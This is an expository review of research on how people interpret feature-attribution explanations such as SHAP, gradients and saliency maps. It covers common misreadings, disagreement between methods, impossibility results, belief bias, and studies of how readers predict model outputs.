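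The 28.7% reflects more than one kind of mistake. The unanswerable questions asked what would happen if a feature increased, what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50, and whether a feature was the most important one for all applicants. Some people may have avoided "cannot tell" because test questions usually have an answer. Others may have reasoned that paying bills on time must help, which counted as wrong even if it was true of the model. Still, they did not separate what the scores showed from what they already believed. Another group first practised with a chatbot that pointed out the limits of the scores and supplied a more suitable explanation. That group got 65.7% of the unanswerable questions right, so much of the misreading seems correctable.

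People can over-interpret even explanations they understand well. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports that people interpreted the stated content of explanations well but struggled to recognise what the explanations left unspecified. Feature importance was among the types of explanation they understood best and over-interpreted most.

A dependence plot, which shows the scores of many people at once, can lead to the same mistake. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a doctor who sees that the scores for age rise as patients get older. The doctor might conclude that the model's prediction also rises with age, but it may not, because the scores of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, may also depend on age and can offset the rise.

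### A cause in the world

A person can know exactly how the model would respond to more education without knowing how someone's income would respond. Suppose that employers pay for experience, but the data have no column for it. The model will probably use age as a substitute. A score of +0.6 for age then correctly describes the model, although growing older without gaining experience would not raise anyone's pay. Rerunning the model with a higher age would show only how its prediction changes, so working out the effect on pay requires evidence about people.

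*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of user. An engineer wants to understand a particular model, perhaps to find bugs, while a scientist uses a model as a stand-in for nature, for example to rank the genes that may influence a disease. Scores that work well for the engineer may not suit the scientist.

The terminology makes the confusion worse. Specialists call SHAP "interventional" when it hides a feature by filling in values from the whole population. The word refers to changing the model's inputs, not anything in the real world. But according to *We Need Explanation Cards*, a common misinterpretation is that interventional SHAP gives insight into real-world statistical or causal relationships.

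### The worth of the information

The last misreading is to take a score as the value of knowing the feature, so that a low score seems to mark information the model could do without. Suppose the data contain education in two identical columns, and the model relies on both equally. Each column gets a score of +0.45, so age, at +0.6, now has the longest bar, and education appears to have dropped to second and third place. But the model's predictions are the same as before, and the two education columns together still contribute +0.9.

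Someone simplifying the model might delete both columns because their scores are modest, and so lose the most influential information, even though deleting one copy and retraining would lose nothing. The scores can't show this difference because they divide one prediction among the features of one finished model. Exact copies are rare in practice, but features that overlap heavily, such as years of education and highest qualification, are common. Two genes that nearly always vary together could also share credit and rank lower on a scientist's list.

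The division also depends on the model and the method. If the model uses only the first copy, interventional SHAP gives the copies +0.9 and 0. If the software instead fills in hidden values from people who match on the known features, each copy gets +0.45 even though the model ignores the second, because knowing either copy reveals the other.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly related, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The Lean proof checker has verified the proof. Two equally accurate models may rely on different copies of education. A ranking that is faithful to each model changes from one model to the other, so it is not stable, while a ranking that stays the same misdescribes one of them. The only way to avoid both problems is to leave the two copies unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. There may therefore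 be no settled answer to which of two overlapping features matters more.

### What data scientists expect scores to mean

Professionals make some of these mistakes too. In 2022, Dennis Collaris, Hilde Weerts and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology compared data scientists' expectations of local feature importance with what the methods compute. Many of the expectations did not match, as Collaris and Weerts explain in *Data scientists don't always ask questions persistently enough*, an article in the university's newspaper, Cursor.

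They trace the problem to two incompatible meanings of "importance". A gradient-based method measures how the prediction responds to a tiny change in the feature. An ablation-based method removes the feature, for example by replacing an age of 25 with every other possible age, and measures how much the prediction changes on average. Weerts points out that ablation can show that being 25 matters without showing what would happen if the person were older or younger. In Model B above, the curve is flat at 14 years, so a gradient-based score for education would be zero, but SHAP, which works by hiding features, gives +0.9.

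Some of the data scientists expected a combination of the two meanings. Weerts partly blames convenient software, because people import a popular package and assume that its results are right if they look logical. Kaur and colleagues' survey is consistent with this, since few participants could accurately describe what such tools display.

Data scientists often see scores with both meanings for the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Twenty-two almost always used several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. When asked what counts as a disagreement, 21 mentioned different top features, 19 mentioned different signs, and 18 mentioned a different order among the top features.

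Almost none of the participants cared about the numbers themselves. Twenty-four correctly said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable, but their reasoning rested partly on the mistaken belief that SHAP scores sum to the probability of the predicted class. In the income example the scores sum to +1.3, which can't be a probability. This error may not matter to people who look only at ranks and signs, but a duplicated feature can change the ranks.

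Krishna and colleagues also measured how much six methods disagreed. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, they compared the 11 highest-scoring words under each pair of methods. Most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of those words. LIME and SHAP agreed much more closely when they scored whole regions of photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) found notable differences in the size and sign of scores for models built from decision trees.

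Some of this disagreement may come from the two meanings of importance. On data about criminal defendants, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Both measure sensitivity to small changes. Integrated gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, and both of these measure something closer to a contribution. Methods from different pairs agreed poorly.

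### Choosing between methods that disagree

To see how people choose between conflicting explanations, Krishna and colleagues ran an online study with 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Each saw five pairs of bar charts for a neural network that predicted whether a defendant would be rated at high risk of reoffending. The two charts in a pair used different methods to explain the same prediction. In 68% of cases, participants said the charts mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw any disagreement, they said which chart they would rely on, or answered that it depended.

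They chose SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and the method that multiplies gradient by input in only 7.0%. Three kinds of reason dominated:

- 33% concerned the method in general, such as its theory, its stability or how recently its paper appeared.
- 32% were that one chart fitted the participant's intuition better. One person rejected a chart because it seemed unlikely that every feature had pushed the prediction the same way.
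- 23% were that LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for data in tables.

A method's theory is a sensible reason to choose it, particularly if it leads someone to ask what the scores measure. Intuition and custom are weaker reasons. Someone who picks the chart that fits their intuition is choosing an explanation for how plausible it seems rather than how faithful it is to the model. A method chosen by custom may be a good one, but custom doesn't explain what its scores mean.

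Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses described either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. That is 12 people, because only 14 participants said they met disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as using the best-documented package, and five had no answer. The other two suggested measuring faithfulness.

Some researchers would rather prevent the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training a model so that different methods give more similar explanations of it, with an adjustable level of agreement. This would spare data scientists from choosing between conflicting explanations. But even if every method gave the same score, a reader would still be wrong to treat it as a cause or as advice on what to change.

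### What a perfect reader could infer

Better training might cure all these misreadings, but Kumar and colleagues argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that even someone who made none of them could often learn too little from the scores. In their analysis, the mathematics gives the scores properties that may not match what people expect of an explanation. They also compared the scores with established accounts of what people want from explanations, and found that the scores fell short. They conclude that Shapley values solve a different problem, a game-theoretic one, from the one users have.

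A score's mathematical meaning depends partly on how the software hides a feature. If the software fills in values from the whole population, it queries the model about people who almost never exist, such as 18-year-olds with doctorates, and the model's predictions for them affect the score. Filling in values only from similar people avoids this, but it can give credit to a column that the model never uses, such as the copy of education.

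A feature can also get a nonzero score when changing it would not change the model's answer for that person. Imagine a model that answers "yes, high income" for everyone with a degree, and for people without a degree only if they work full time. The population is evenly divided among the four combinations. For a graduate who works part time, the model answers yes, as it would if they worked full time. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the base value is 0.75, and SHAP gives the degree +0.375 and part-time work −0.125. Part-time work gets a negative score because revealing it before the degree lowers the expected answer from 0.75 to 0.5, while revealing it after the degree changes nothing, and SHAP averages the two effects.

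*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature irrelevant if it appears in no irreducible rule that explains the prediction. Here "has a degree" is enough to guarantee a yes, so working hours are irrelevant. The paper proves that for functions of true-or-false features, irrelevant features can even get larger Shapley values than relevant ones. It leaves the question of how often this happens in practice to future research. A defender of SHAP could reject this definition of relevance, because part-time work does lower the model's expected output for someone whose education is unknown.

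Bilodeau and colleagues prove a broader result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). It has four conditions:

- The method is *complete*, so its scores sum to the output minus the average output over some baseline.
- The method is *linear*, so if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.
- The possible models are varied enough that behaviour near one case doesn't determine behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily qualify.
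- The baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood that the reader is asking about.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. When a method has these two properties, using its scores to infer how a model behaves near a case can be no better than random guessing. In the three income models, for example, changing the curve for people with 10 or 12 years of education shifts the average, which can keep the score at +0.9 whatever the curve does between 14 and 16 years. A reader who sees only the score therefore can't tell Model A from Model C.

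The result also applies to recourse, which means advising a person what to change to get a different outcome, and to finding out whether a model relies on a spurious feature. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. To learn what two more years of education would do, a user can change 14 to 16 and run the model again. In the invented example, this takes one query and gives 60%, 45% or 29%, with no attribution needed.

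The theorem shows what can go wrong, but not how often readers go wrong with the models people build. Most real income models probably resemble Model A more than Model C, so a reader who assumed that more education helps would usually be right, but mainly because of what people already know about education and income.

### The narrower question

One reply to these criticisms is that the scores were never meant for the tasks they fail at. SHAP has a narrower purpose. It measures how much the model's output for a person differs from its average output, and uses a fixed rule to divide that difference among the features. For the person in the income example, the output is 1.3 above average in log-odds, and the rule assigns 0.9 of that to education. This is true for Models A, B and C.

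In some settings, a reader can infer more from a score. Kumar and colleagues accept Shapley values in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation, and the impossibility result has exceptions such as linear models. A person with 14 years of education is one year above the average of 13, so if the education curve is a straight line, a score of +0.9 means that each year adds 0.9 to the log-odds. Two more years would add 1.8 and raise the chance of a high income from 45% to 83%. For models that add up one curve per feature, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* notes that differences between scores exactly match changes in the prediction. In Model A, the score is +0.9 at 14 years and +1.5 at 16, so the log-odds rise by 0.6. But the reader needs the scores at both values and must know that the model has this form, which a single bar chart doesn't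 show.

A nonzero score from interventional SHAP also proves that the model uses the feature somewhere, because a feature the model never uses always scores zero. That can be reason enough to investigate, for instance when the feature is a person's race or a stray word from an email header. But a nonzero score doesn't prove that the feature affects this particular prediction, as the example of the part-time graduate shows.

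The reply is a sound defence of the mathematics, but it helps only readers who want to know what the scores measure. Xuan and colleagues recorded the questions participants asked chatbots while looking at either SHAP scores or a set of curves showing how the prediction would change with each feature. Participants could not have answered 77.5% of these questions from the explanation on the screen, according to an automated classification that may contain some errors. The share may be too high, because each participant had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants and may have run out of simpler ones. Among people who saw the SHAP scores, the most common question that the scores could not resolve was what the applicant could change to get a better result.

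## Filling gaps with one's own reasoning

Even someone who knows what a score measures has to guess how the model used the feature. If a model classifies a hotel review as fake and the heatmap marks the word "Chicago" in dark red, the map shows that the word mattered, but not why. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) discusses this example from earlier research. The fake reviews came from paid writers who made up stays at Chicago hotels. Few readers would guess from the heatmap that the word mattered because people who invent a stay are less likely to give details such as a street or neighbourhood.

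When an explanation leaves gaps, readers usually fill them with their own reasoning. In *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, Sevastjanova and El-Assady argue that people complete an explanation from their knowledge of the world and so reach wrong conclusions about the model. They consider text especially risky because everyone is familiar with language, but a language model learns it very differently from people. Their position paper includes no experiment, but studies have observed the behaviour. In Schuff and colleagues' rating study, a word's sentiment influenced how important people thought it was to the AI, even though the colours highlighting the words were random. Some of the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues studied thought up reasons for a suspicious spike in a plot for age.

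### Inferring an intention behind the marks

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, explain this behaviour with an idea from social science. People explain someone's actions by the chain of events that led to them (*causal attribution*) and by the beliefs and goals behind them (*social attribution*). They use social attribution even for things without a mind. Heider and Simmel (1944) found that people attributed emotions and intentions to simple moving shapes. Similarly, someone who sees highlighted words tends to imagine a person with a highlighter and to infer why that person marked them.

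People highlight text for different reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two main ways to read the marks. They may be a *summary*, meaning that the model first picked out the important words and then decided from those alone, so the unmarked words had no influence. Or they may be *evidence*, meaning that the model decided from the whole text and then picked words that support the decision, so the unmarked words may have had a lot of influence. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, list further reasons why people mark text, for instance because it is easy to forget, unclear or contrary to what they believe. The marks look the same in every case. As *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) puts it, the evidence from an explanation method has no meaning until someone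 interprets it.

Highlighted words can hide the reason for a decision even in systems that seem to guarantee the summary reading. In these systems, a selector picks words from the text and a predictor receives only those words. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of an invented film review, whose writer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran", which often occurs in negative reviews in its training data. But it has learned to pick the words people would highlight, so it passes on "disappointed", and the predictor outputs "negative".

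The highlight is faithful in the narrow sense that the predictor received only the highlighted text. A reader would conclude that the model had made an innocent mistake about one word, even though replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the prediction.

A selector could even encode its decision in the positions of the words it marks, regardless of what the words are. To see whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict a system's decisions from the marked positions alone. On film reviews with two classes, it was right 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another, compared with 50% for random guessing. This doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions, because useful words may tend to appear in different places in positive and negative reviews.

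Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that an explanation should be faithful and match the intention that readers will attribute to it. Their system predicts from the full text, selects some words, and then checks that those words alone lead to the same prediction, so readers who take the words as evidence for the prediction are right. But the study had no participants, so the list of what readers infer from highlights is Jacovi and Goldberg's own judgement.

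### Comparing the model's map with one's own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned a similar idea into a formula and tested it on people. Their theory has two parts. Without an explanation, people expect the AI to give the answer they would give. When they see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn for each possible answer, and move towards the answer whose map fits better:

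$$P(c \mid e, x) \;\propto\; P(c \mid x)\,\exp\bigl(\lambda \cdot \mathrm{sim}(e, e_c)\bigr)$$

Here $P(c \mid x)$ is the person's belief, before seeing the map $e$, that the AI will label image $x$ as $c$. The person's own map for that label is $e_c$, and "sim" is the similarity between the two maps, from 0 to 1. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly similarity counts.

In one of the study's images, people without a map leaned towards "toaster", and the map moved them to the AI's real answer, "quill". As an example with invented numbers, suppose the initial beliefs are 70% for "toaster" and 30% for "quill", the map's similarity to the drawings is 0.2 for the toaster and 0.6 for the quill, and $\lambda$ is 5. The map then multiplies the odds of "quill" by $e^{5 \times 0.4}$, or about 7.4, which raises the belief in it from 30% to 76%.

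The experiment used 89 photographs, of which the AI had misclassified 59. Participants guessed which of two labels the AI had given each photograph, 41 of them without a map and 46 with one. Other people drew the regions they thought important for each label. Without a map, participants chose the true label 73% of the time, although the AI was wrong on two thirds of the photographs. Maps improved predictions by about 14 percentage points when the AI was wrong and worsened them by about 3 points when it was right. Across photographs, the formula's predictions of how many people would choose the AI's label had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual results. A version of the formula that ignored the maps predicted significantly worse.

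The maps helped on average partly because the AI made many mistakes. At the same rates, the gain would disappear if the AI were right on about four fifths of the images. The drawings also came from an unusually uniform group, because Yang and colleagues excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew regions for the true labels, mostly for departing too far from the average. The formula therefore describes a typical reader in an easy visual task, but it is still direct evidence that people read a map by comparing it with their own expectations.

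### What an outsider could learn

Chen and colleagues argue that a reader with no expectations would learn very little. They distinguish three things a person may want to understand: the right answer for a case, the model's answer, and whether the model is wrong. Their example is an alien who knows no human language and sees a model sort articles by topic. A highlight on "basketball" can teach the alien that the model associates this string with the label "sports", but it can't help the alien judge whether the article is about sports, because the alien doesn't know what basketball is.

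Software computes attributions from the model, so they contain no information about the truth beyond what the model already has. Chen and colleagues prove, for single cases, that if the prediction is the best answer the model can give, someone who sees it and knows nothing about the subject can't use the attribution to improve on it. Explanations can therefore make a person and a model together more accurate than the model alone only if the person knows something about the subject.

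They describe two kinds of useful knowledge. The first is about *relevance*, such as knowing that a defendant's race should not affect a prediction of reoffending. The second is about *mechanism*. For example, a person may know that education tends to lower reoffending, and so distrust a model that predicts reoffending because the defendant has a degree. An attribution lets people apply this knowledge to the model's prediction. The developers could also add information about the truth that even the alien could use, for example that the model is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important word.

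Chen and colleagues then tested how intuitions affect agreement with a model. They showed 242 people eight short profiles, each with an invented prediction of whether the person earned more than $50,000 and a highlight on the feature that supposedly mattered most. For 136 participants, the two features were age and education. For the other 106, they were "feature A" and "feature B", which removed most intuitions. Participants who saw "feature A" and "feature B" agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw age and education.

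The gap isn't surprising, since the people in the profiles were either young with high education or middle-aged with low education, and half of the predictions were the opposite of what one would expect from education. Someone who judged by education alone would have agreed with half of the predictions.

A better test of the explanation comes from the 70 people who believed that education matters more than age and that both raise income. When a prediction fitted the education in a profile and the highlight was on education, they agreed 90.7% of the time. When the same kind of prediction came with a highlight on age, which pointed the wrong way, they agreed 83.6% of the time, a difference of ten judgements out of 140. When the prediction contradicted education, agreement fell to 25% or less. People mostly judged the prediction, and the explanation made a small difference. The profiles had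 no true incomes, so the study can't show whether anyone's judgement improved.

### Tests that reward what people already believe

People can often predict what a sensible model will output without seeing any explanation. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) examines how this affects comparisons of attribution methods. Psychologists call it *belief bias* when people judge an argument by whether its content is believable instead of whether it is logical. For example, if no animals can fly, and birds and cats are animals, it follows that neither birds nor cats can fly, but people reject the conclusion about birds more often.

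González and colleagues used models that answer questions by picking out words from a Wikipedia passage. One was accurate. Another took the last word of the question and answered with its first occurrence in the passage. Participants predicted the model's answer and then saw its actual answer. They were given either no explanation or the ten words scored highest by integrated gradients or by the plain gradient. Some passages also contained a distractor, a sentence that misleads models but not people. The table shows how often participants predicted the model's answer correctly, leaving out each person's first 15 questions.

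| Model and passages | No explanation | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, ordinary | 45% | 84% | 79% |
| Accurate model, distractors | 38% | 52% | 49% |
| Odd rule, ordinary | 16% | 58% | 69% |
| Odd rule, distractors | 12% | 63% | 72% |

Without explanations, people correctly predicted the accurate model's answers almost three times as often as the odd model's. When predicting the odd model on ordinary passages, they gave the true answer 48% of the time, even though they repeatedly saw the model answer differently. Integrated gradients and the plain gradient both helped people predict both models, so the explanations did more than confirm beliefs. But a researcher who tested only the accurate model would have preferred integrated gradients, even though the plain gradient worked better for the odd model, which departed from people's expectations.

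In a second experiment, 48 people saw highlights from two models side by side and chose the model they thought would work better in practice. When they compared the accurate model with the odd one, they were right 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with the plain gradient, not a significant difference. When they compared the accurate model with a mediocre but sensible one, they were right 85% of the time with the plain gradient but only 52% with integrated gradients, no better than guessing. They could no longer find the better model by rejecting the one with absurd highlights. In about half of their comments on integrated gradients, they complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant.

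The study provides stronger evidence that rankings can change than it does for the plain gradient. The first experiment spread 123 people over 12 conditions, about ten in each. The highlights also marked the words that mattered most for where the answer starts and ends, so participants may often have copied a marked phrase without working out the rule. González and colleagues also point out that the model may have relied on words that look irrelevant.

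### How well expectations match real models

Filling gaps with one's own beliefs does no harm if those beliefs are right about the model. Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2021), in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?*, measured how well they match for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a context and a hypothesis and decides whether the context implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

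The human explanations came from an existing dataset, Adversarial NLI. Its annotators received a context and a label, and tried to write a hypothesis for which a model would give the wrong label. When they succeeded, they explained why their label was correct and why they thought the model had failed. Prasad and colleagues turned these explanations into a score for each word, and compared the scores with the absolute values of integrated gradients. They used three ways of scoring word $i$:

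- The *hard* score is 1 if the word appears in the explanation $e$ and isn't a common word such as "the", and 0 otherwise.
- The *soft* score is $|IG_{m'}(x, e)_i|$, the word's integrated gradient in a second model $m'$. This model reads the explanation along with the sentences $x$, and also has to judge whether the explanation belongs to them. It can therefore pick up synonyms and paraphrases.
- The *expert* score is $\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} \text{expert}_{k,i}$, the share of three experts who thought the annotator considered the word important. The experts were three of the researchers, and they scored 60 examples.

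In an invented example, the context is "The museum opened in 1990 and closed in 2005" and the hypothesis is "It lasted twenty years". The annotator explains that 1990 to 2005 is only fifteen years and that the model may be bad at subtraction. The table includes only six words for simplicity.

| | museum | opened | 1990 | closed | 2005 | twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (integrated gradients) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
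| Hard score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expert score | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |

The model's row correlates with the hard scores at $r = 0.82$ and with the expert scores at $r = 0.70$. The soft scores would need a trained model, but they could give "twenty" some weight because the explanation contains "fifteen".

Some of this correlation could be accidental, for example if models always give high scores to words in certain positions. Prasad and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with an explanation written for a different example, which gives a baseline correlation $r_R$. The final measure averages the difference over all examples:

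$$\Delta A = \tanh\Bigl(\text{mean}\bigl[\operatorname{arctanh}(r) - \operatorname{arctanh}(r_R)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

The function arctanh stretches the scale near 1 and −1, which makes correlations easier to average, and tanh reverses this. If the unrelated explanation mentioned only "1990", its hard scores would have a correlation of 0.35 with the model's. The difference between the arctanh values would be 1.16 − 0.36 = 0.80, and the alignment for this one example would be tanh(0.80), or 0.66.

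The researchers compared eight models. Six were transformers, the design behind modern language models. These were the smaller "base" and the "large" versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The other two were BInferSent, which reads words in sequence with an older kind of network, and a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. The alignment figures below are for the 60 examples with expert scores, and every model got all 60 wrong.

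| Model | Accuracy | Hard | Soft | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 48% | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| ELECTRA-base | 52% | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| RoBERTa-base | 50% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| BERT-large | 49% | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa-large | 55% | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA-large | 58% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| BInferSent | 40% | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Bag of words | 36% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

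BERT-base had the highest alignment on all three measures, and each base model scored higher than its large version. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the two simplest models scored lower than BERT-base. Accuracy didn't predict alignment either. Its correlation with the expert measure was 0.42, but this fell to −0.04 without the bag-of-words model, which was poor on both. The one exception was a correlation of 0.39 between accuracy and the hard measure over all the examples that each model got wrong. Alignment was unrelated to accuracy on HANS, a test designed to catch models that use crude shortcuts such as counting shared words.

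Even the highest correlation, 0.39, is modest, so someone who filled the gaps with these annotators' expectations would often be wrong about what the model used. But nobody in the study read an attribution. The study compared expectations with integrated gradients, and a low correlation could mean that the expectations were wrong, that integrated gradients misrepresented the model, or that the scoring failed to capture what the annotators meant. The last is a real possibility, since the hard and soft scores had correlations of only 0.24 and 0.14 with the expert scores. The annotators had also written about whichever model they were trying to fool, not these eight, and every example was one a model had got wrong. People's expectations may be much closer to what models do on examples they get right.

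### The same comparison for images

Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, later applied a similar idea to image models. They compare the region a saliency map highlights with a region that should matter to a person. One measure divides the area the two regions share by the area they cover together. If the highlighted region has 40 pixels, the person's has 60 and they share 20, the result is 20/80, or 0.25. The other measure counts how often the map's brightest point falls inside the person's region. Averaging either measure over a dataset gives the model's *explanation alignment*.

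The measure can reveal when a model gets the right answer for a bad reason. Bang and colleagues added a coloured square to pictures of handwritten digits and trained one model on pictures where the colour gave away the digit. That model was 99.6% accurate on such pictures, slightly better than a model trained with random colours. But the brightest point in its attribution map was on the digit in only 4.8% of pictures, compared with 69.9% for the other model.

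The results were harder to interpret for 195 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some accurate models had low alignment, and some well-aligned models were inaccurate. Alignment also did not predict how well a model adapted to a new set of images. Alignment scores depended heavily on the attribution method. The area measure ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, a method for networks that scan an image in small windows. Transformers scored lower partly because plain gradients produce blocky maps for them, so a low score can be due to the attribution method as much as to the model.

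The "human explanations" in this study are further from what people really expect than those in the language study. For ImageNet, they are boxes that annotators drew around objects, and for the digits, they are the pixels of the digit. As in the language study, no one had to interpret an attribution map.

### Whether explanations should look plausible

One argument for plausible explanations is that people can use only what they can connect to something they know. Chen and colleagues' alien learns little from "basketball", and González and colleagues' participants did no better than chance when the marked words seemed irrelevant to them. Prasad and colleagues add that a model that relies on what people expect is less likely to be right for the wrong reasons. They also cite research in which people made better decisions with an AI's help when they correctly understood where it succeeds and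 fails, and they think predictability may be worth some loss of accuracy.

This is a good reason to build models that rely on sensible features, but a much weaker reason to choose or adjust *explanations* so that they look sensible. Like Gilpin and colleagues, Jacovi and Goldberg object to persuasive explanations on ethical grounds. They argue that if the model is wrong, such an explanation turns an innocent mistake into something like a lie. Training a system to highlight the words people would highlight might produce a selector like theirs, which hides "Iran" behind "disappointed".

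Yang and colleagues' results support this position. Their maps helped when the AI was wrong, which is generally when it attends to something people don't expect. A method that made every map resemble people's own drawings would remove the difference that let participants notice something was odd.

An implausible map should prompt a closer look, but the fault may lie in the attribution method rather than the model. A plausible map is even weaker evidence that the model is sound. Bang and colleagues suggest that if every apple in the training data was red, a model could use only the apple in a photograph and still rely entirely on its colour. The map would cover the apple perfectly, and most readers would assume that the model has learned what an apple looks like. Testing the model on a green apple would be a better way to check whether it has.

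## Predicting what the model will do

To predict a model's output, people have to combine several scores and whatever they remember of earlier cases into a single answer. Most studies that use forward simulation record only whether the answer was right. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) also studied how people reached their answers. They asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting an AI's decisions, turned the strategies they heard into a computer model, and compared it with the answers of 335 people online.

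### Four strategies

In the examples the researchers quote, the AI sorted red wines into two types from five measurements, including alcohol, sulphates and "vinegar taint". The names "Type 1" and "Type 2" hid which wines were better. Each student saw two of three displays: no scores, signed scores or importance scores. The importance display included only the scores that supported the AI's prediction, and didn't show which type that was. For each wine, students predicted the AI's answer without scores, predicted again with any scores their display included, and then learned the answer.

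An invented wine shows how the strategies differ. The AI classifies it as Type 1, and the table leaves out two of the five measurements.

| | Alcohol | Sulphates | Vinegar taint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | high | low | high |
| Signed score | 0.4 towards Type 2 | 0.5 towards Type 1 | 0.3 towards Type 1 |
| Importance score | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Some students decided which features mattered in general and looked only at those. A student who looks only at alcohol and remembers that strong wines were usually Type 2 answers Type 2 and is wrong. Students without scores generally worked this way. One guessed that vinegar taint mattered and said, "I'm ignoring the rest."

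*Salient features.* Others use the scores to choose which features to look at. The longest bars here are for sulphates and vinegar taint. The reader recalls an earlier wine with low sulphates and a high vinegar taint, which was Type 1, and answers Type 1. For the next wine, the longest bars may be for other features, and the reader would look at those instead.

Readers can predict the model's answer by summing the scores for each type. With signed scores, they compare 0.5 + 0.3 for Type 1 with 0.4 for Type 2 and answer Type 1. Students usually did this roughly, by looking at the largest bars or counting the bars on each side. With importance scores, readers have to remember which way each feature points. Someone who wrongly thinks that a high vinegar taint points to Type 2 compares 0.5 with 0.3 and still gets the right answer.

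A few students treated the bars as if they were the measurements. Suppose sulphates had the longest bar for two earlier wines, both Type 2, and have the longest bar again for a third. A student who answers Type 2 again is wrong, because the earlier wines were high in sulphates and this one is low.

Every student who saw signed scores summed them. Students who saw importance scores variously summed them, focused on salient features or looked for patterns in the bars, and some stopped using the scores altogether. One had relied on them a lot but gave up because the resulting predictions were sometimes "wrong anyway".

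### Modelling the reader's memory

Except for summing signed scores, all these strategies rely on memory. Bin Rawshan and colleagues therefore built their model on a theory from psychology called instance-based learning, in which people decide by recalling similar past cases. The similarity between a new case $x$ and a remembered case $x'$ is

$$S(x, x') = e^{-\alpha\, d(x, x') + A}, \qquad A = -\lambda \ln(\Delta t)$$

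Here $d$ is the distance between the two cases on the features the strategy uses, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The activation $A$ fades with the time $\Delta t$ since the person saw the old case, and the person can't recall a case whose activation is below a threshold. The researchers took $\lambda = 0.5$ from earlier work, so the formula simplifies to $e^{-\alpha d}/\sqrt{\Delta t}$. If two old cases are equally close to the new one but the person saw one four times as long ago, that one counts half as much.

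The chance of answering "Type 1" is the total similarity of the remembered Type 1 wines, divided by the total for all remembered wines. Suppose $\alpha$ is 25 and a reader remembers two wines. One was Type 1, at a distance of 0.02, nine steps ago. The other was Type 2, at a distance of 0.06, one step ago. After fading, their similarities are 0.20 and 0.22, so the reader answers "Type 1" with a probability of 48%. Without fading, the probability would be 73%.

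Summing has its own formula:

$$P(\text{Type 1}) = \sigma\Bigl(\zeta \sum_r a_r\, y_r\Bigr)$$

Here $a_r$ is the size of each score, and $y_r$ is +1 for a feature that points to Type 1 and −1 for one that points to Type 2. The function $\sigma$ converts the total to a probability, and $\zeta$ sets how strongly the reader responds to the total. Signed scores supply $y_r$, but a reader with importance scores has to infer it from similar past cases. The average $\zeta$ among the online participants was about 2.8. At that value, a reader shown the signed scores for the invented wine, which sum to 0.4 in favour of Type 1, has a 75% chance of answering correctly.

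### The online study

The 335 participants had passed a test on how to read the display, which another 165 people failed. Each saw one kind of display and predicted the output of one of three models, which classified incomes, wines or the trees covering a patch of forest. In each of two sessions, they practised on ten cases with feedback. They then predicted 18 cases with the scores and 18 without, in random order and with no feedback. The table shows how often they were right.

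| Display | Incomes | Forest cover | Wines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed scores, shown at test | 86% | 95% | 84% |
| Importance scores, shown at test | 80% | 62% | 65% |
| Signed scores, removed at test | 80% | 57% | 67% |
| Importance scores, removed at test | 74% | 59% | 69% |
| Never any scores | 68% | 58% | 61% |

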